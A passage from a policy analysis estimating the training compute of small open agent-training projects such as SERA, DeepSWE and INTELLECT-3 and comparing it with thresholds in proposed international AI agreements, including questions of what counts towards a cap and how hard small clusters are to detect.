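| DeepSWE | 9,180 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 9.8 × 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²² |
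| INTELLECT-3, final RL run | 120,000 | 2.1 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²³ | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| INTELLECT-3, whole two months | 750,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 8.0 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |

The GLM-4.5-Air row assumes that each of Prime Intellect's six servers had eight chips. The last row assumes that all 512 chips in Prime Intellect's cluster ran throughout the two months, so it includes experiments and idle time. Chips can do twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so a run that used it could exceed its figure in the last column.

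Counting tokens provides a check. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter to generate a token, and six to learn from one. At Shen and colleagues' price per trajectory, 960 chip-hours pay for about 10,300 trajectories. Each has at most 32,768 tokens, and the student goes through them three times:

6 × 32.8 billion parameters × 10,300 × 32,768 × 3 ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The teacher's two attempts per trajectory add about 8 per cent. The total implies a utilisation of only about 6 per cent. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the rule leaves out *attention*, in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. Attention takes a lot of compute in long texts.

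The same check suggests that 30 per cent utilisation is too high for INTELLECT-3's RL run. If all 2.5 million rollouts had filled the longest training sequence of 72,000 tokens, generating and learning from them would have taken about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Attention might quadruple that figure at full length, but many rollouts were surely shorter. The run may therefore have used less than 10²³ FLOP, although its chip-hours at 30 per cent utilisation imply more. An inspector who knows only the chip-hours could reach a different verdict from one who can read the training logs.

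### Which runs each cap would stop

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify thresholds: the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

| Threshold in FLOP | Proposal | Rule above it | Runs above it at 30% utilisation |
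|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2025 draft agreement | Approval and monitoring | INTELLECT-3, with DeepSWE just below |
| 10²³, post-training | 2025 draft agreement | Ban | INTELLECT-3 |
| 10²⁴ | 2025 draft agreement | Ban | None |
| 10²⁵ | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre | Licence | None |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban | None |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre | Ban | None |

SERA and the two-day GLM-4.5-Air run would each have used less than 10²² FLOP even at full utilisation. DeepSWE would have reached 10²² FLOP at about 31 per cent utilisation, so its developers would have been wise to ask for approval. The whole INTELLECT-3 project would have exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP only if utilisation was above 37 per cent.

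Some proposals also limit how fast a cluster can compute. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100s. INTELLECT-3's cluster had a peak speed of about 5 × 10¹⁷, so it would need a licence even though its total compute is far below the same proposal's 10²⁵ threshold. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, and the cluster falls below it. For post-training, *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, with no FLOP threshold, so the rule could apply to a $2,000 run like SERA.

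The draft agreement's limit on unmonitored hardware affects small developers more than its FLOP thresholds do. On 16 H100s, SERA's 960 chip-hours would take two and a half days, DeepSWE's training 24 days and INTELLECT-3's final RL run 10 months. The limit also caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes, which allows only nine H200s. Updating all the weights of GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with a standard optimiser takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.7 terabytes. A developer with unmonitored chips could therefore run out of memory long before reaching 10²² FLOP, and would then have to train a LoRA adapter or choose a smaller model.

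### The compute inside a downloaded model

The learning rule of six operations per parameter and token also gives an estimate of pre-training compute. Alibaba has reported about 36 trillion training tokens for the Qwen3 family, and Z.ai about 23 trillion for GLM-4.5. If those figures hold for the particular models that the projects used:

- Qwen3-32B: 6 × 32.8 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP
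- GLM-4.5-Air: 6 × 12 billion × 23 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.5-Air both exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for the draft's ban. This doesn't depend on their exact token counts, because Qwen3-32B would cross the threshold after 5 trillion training tokens and GLM-4.5-Air after 14 trillion. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

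DeepSWE's training used about 1/700 as much compute as the pre-training of its starting model, and SERA's used about 1/7,000 as much as the pre-training of its own. SERA also needed a teacher model that someone else had trained. None of this pre-training would have exceeded a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP or higher. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, what a developer could do would depend on whether models released before the cap remained available.

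Suppose they do. At 30 per cent utilisation, 10²² FLOP is about 9,400 H100-hours, enough for nine SERA runs or one DeepSWE run without approval. With approval, the developer could use up to 10²³ FLOP, enough for about a million rollouts that each use as much compute as DeepSWE's. They could also train a much stronger model. At the speed Prime Intellect reports for GLM-5, 1,000 RL steps would take at most 18,700 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the post-training limit. Public environments are very useful in this case, because the developer can use the whole allowance to have the model practise in them.

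Governments would struggle to end this situation. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that states may be unable to prove to one another that they have deleted every copy of a model. The weights of the largest open models are only about a terabyte and are easy to copy. He rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

SERA's $2,000 covers only the last and cheapest part of making an agent. If no strong weights were available, for instance because companies kept theirs private, a developer would have to pre-train a model first. With 10²⁴ FLOP, they could train a model the size of Qwen3-32B on 5 trillion tokens, a seventh of Alibaba's reported total, or an 8-billion-parameter model on about 21 trillion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a run of this size costs around a million dollars. At that rate, repeating Qwen3-32B's pre-training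 would cost about $7 million, and it would be illegal under the draft.

A weaker starting model also needs many more rollouts to learn from hard tasks, and those rollouts probably count towards the post-training limit. Easier public tasks would help, but only up to the level they can teach. The developer could still train its model to imitate a closed one offered through a paid service, since the draft permits existing models to keep running. But the service might forbid this, and SERA's experiments suggest that trajectories without the teacher's full reasoning are much less useful for training.

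### What counts towards the limit

The draft's definition of a training run covers reinforcement learning but doesn't mention rollouts, teachers or the building of environments.

Whether rollouts count as training compute could decide whether INTELLECT-3's final RL run would be legal under the proposed caps. Of the run's 480 chips, 352 generated rollouts and 128 updated the weights. Assuming 30 per cent utilisation, the run used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP with rollouts included, which is above the threshold for the post-training ban. Without them it used 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, which would only require approval. Including rollouts matters less if inspectors count actual operations, because generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it.

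Teachers raise a larger problem. Epoch AI, in an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, identifies three sources of compute when one model learns from another: the student's training, the teacher's training and the teacher's generation of examples. It finds that current policies typically count only the first. SERA's total depends almost entirely on this choice:

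| What counts | Total for SERA, by tokens |
|---|---|
| The student's imitation training | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Also the teacher's rollouts | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Also the teacher's pre-training | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Also the student's own pre-training | 8.8 × 10²⁴ |

Teacher rollouts add little compute even in a much larger project. For CoderForge-Preview, Together AI used Qwen3-Coder-480B to generate 258,000 trajectories of up to 128,000 tokens, then kept the 155,000 that passed the tests. The teacher uses about 35 billion parameters per token, so generating the trajectories took at most 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, excluding attention. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on one pass through the selected trajectories would take up to 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which keeps the total below 10²². Counting the teacher's pre-training would put such projects over the proposed caps, but it would also add the same old training run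 to every student's total, however little compute the student's own training used.

According to Epoch AI, the European Union's AI Act counts the compute used to produce synthetic training data, while President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. Generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training the model. Epoch AI adds that Kimi K2's developers used models to generate training environments, including tools, tasks and grading criteria, and that current counting rules don't clearly cover this work. The rules also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score answers during RL.

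As with General Agent, inference spent on making and selecting tasks would probably fall outside the draft's definition of a training run, but the rest of the agreement might still restrict this work. For runs above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only approved methods, and the draft's list of relevant methods includes data generation and data curation. They also have to hand over all training data before the run starts. In RL, the model produces most of that data during training, so inspectors would presumably have to review the tasks and graders instead.

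Under Article VIII of the draft, a technical body would classify each restricted research activity as either controlled, meaning open to monitoring and review, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, host or teach prohibited research. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted, so an environment for designing drugs would probably be legal, but a collection of general coding tasks that greatly reduces the compute needed to train agents might not be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says monitored runs could keep using algorithms from before the agreement, which suggests developers could still use GRPO with tasks they had already downloaded.

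The draft's training rules also leave unclear whether compute from successive runs on the same model is counted together. Sixteen H100s at 30 per cent utilisation perform 10²² operations in about 24 days and 1.5 × 10²³ in a year. A developer who stopped and restarted every three weeks could exceed the post-training limit within a year while keeping each run below the reporting threshold. Several groups could do this faster by taking turns training one another's published weights. A workable cap would need to count all the training a model has received since the agreement began.

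### How fast the required compute is falling

A fixed cap permits more capable models each year if developers learn to do more with the same compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold per year. If the yearly factor is r, the time for the requirement to fall by a factor of k is:

years = ln k ÷ ln r

By the chip-hour estimate, INTELLECT-3's whole project used eight times the draft's post-training limit. The same result would fit under the limit in 1.9 years if training efficiency improves threefold a year, or in six months if it improves sixtyfold a year. Qwen3-32B's pre-training used about seven times the limit for new models, so the times are almost the same. A hundredfold reduction in compute would take between 1.1 and 4.2 years, a range too wide to help a negotiator much in setting a cap. Applying these rates to post-training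 is also a guess, since the best-known estimate, threefold a year, comes from pre-training.

Scher and colleagues expect this erosion and let the head of the agreement's technical body change a threshold immediately, for up to 30 days, if delay would be dangerous. They worry most that a sudden advance, such as an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference, could threaten the agreement with little warning. Agent training that takes little compute would be such an advance if it produced large gains in general capability. So far, the small projects have brought their models closer to existing ones without surpassing them.

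Better environments can reduce the compute needed for a given score, and so can better algorithms. Zhang and colleagues repaired SWE-Gym's tasks but kept the starting model, algorithm and number of rollouts fixed, so the gain of about 2.5 points came from the repairs. SkyRL-Agent's 1.55-fold speed-up came from software that kept the chips busy, and would have been possible with any tasks.

Reported savings usually have several causes. Shen and colleagues report that SERA matches SWE-smith's results at one fifty-seventh of the cost. Part of the saving comes from cheaper trajectories, which cost about $0.52 each for SWE-smith and $0.187 for SERA, including training. SERA also used a different teacher, GLM-4.5-Air instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a different method of making tasks. With the same teacher and number of trajectories, SERA led by 4.7 points, a much less dramatic result. Dollars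 are a poor measure of compute, because Shen and colleagues could get the same SERA trajectories for half the total cost by renting the teacher through a commercial service.

Barnett's range doesn't separate the savings due to environments from those due to algorithms, and neither Zhang and colleagues' audit nor the SERA experiments measured the two shares in FLOP. A team could measure them by training one starting model on old and new tasks, each with an old and a new algorithm, and recording how much compute each combination needs to reach the same score. If most of the savings come from algorithms, restricting algorithm research could preserve a cap for years. But if environments contribute a large share, that restriction would miss an important cause of the savings, and anyone can already download hundreds of thousands of tasks.

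### What caps need beside them

A compute cap might also slow the research that would make the cap less effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into the original experiments behind 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible even under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a cap of eight H100s per developer. A quarter needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

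Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments, so the researchers used more compute than he counted, but they would probably have used less under a cap. Looser caps may start to have an effect as experiments grow. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount used rose about 2.5-fold per year, and if that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

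The catalogue contains no post-training methods, which may take less compute to invent. SERA's team worked with 32 chips, and Sagtani and Garg ran their whole RL study on one. The draft agreement's 10²³ FLOP limit would hardly have hindered either project. This is a reason to expect agent-training recipes to keep improving under a cap unless governments also restrict the research. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the draft agreement, supports caps but has doubts about using them alone, and favours combining them with legal measures. *The Closing Window* argues that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research.

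Enforcement also gets harder as the relevant clusters shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten divide it into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible at low thresholds, because inspectors can monitor or switch off chips whose location they know, and only a few companies make the essential parts of new ones. Finding hidden chips is the hardest of the three. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is recognisable in satellite images. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

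Every agent-training run in the table above used a cluster too small for this kind of detection. INTELLECT-3's 512 chips would be hard to distinguish from the outside. A container with 100 H100s at 30 per cent utilisation would reach the draft's post-training limit in 39 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that its own limit of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.
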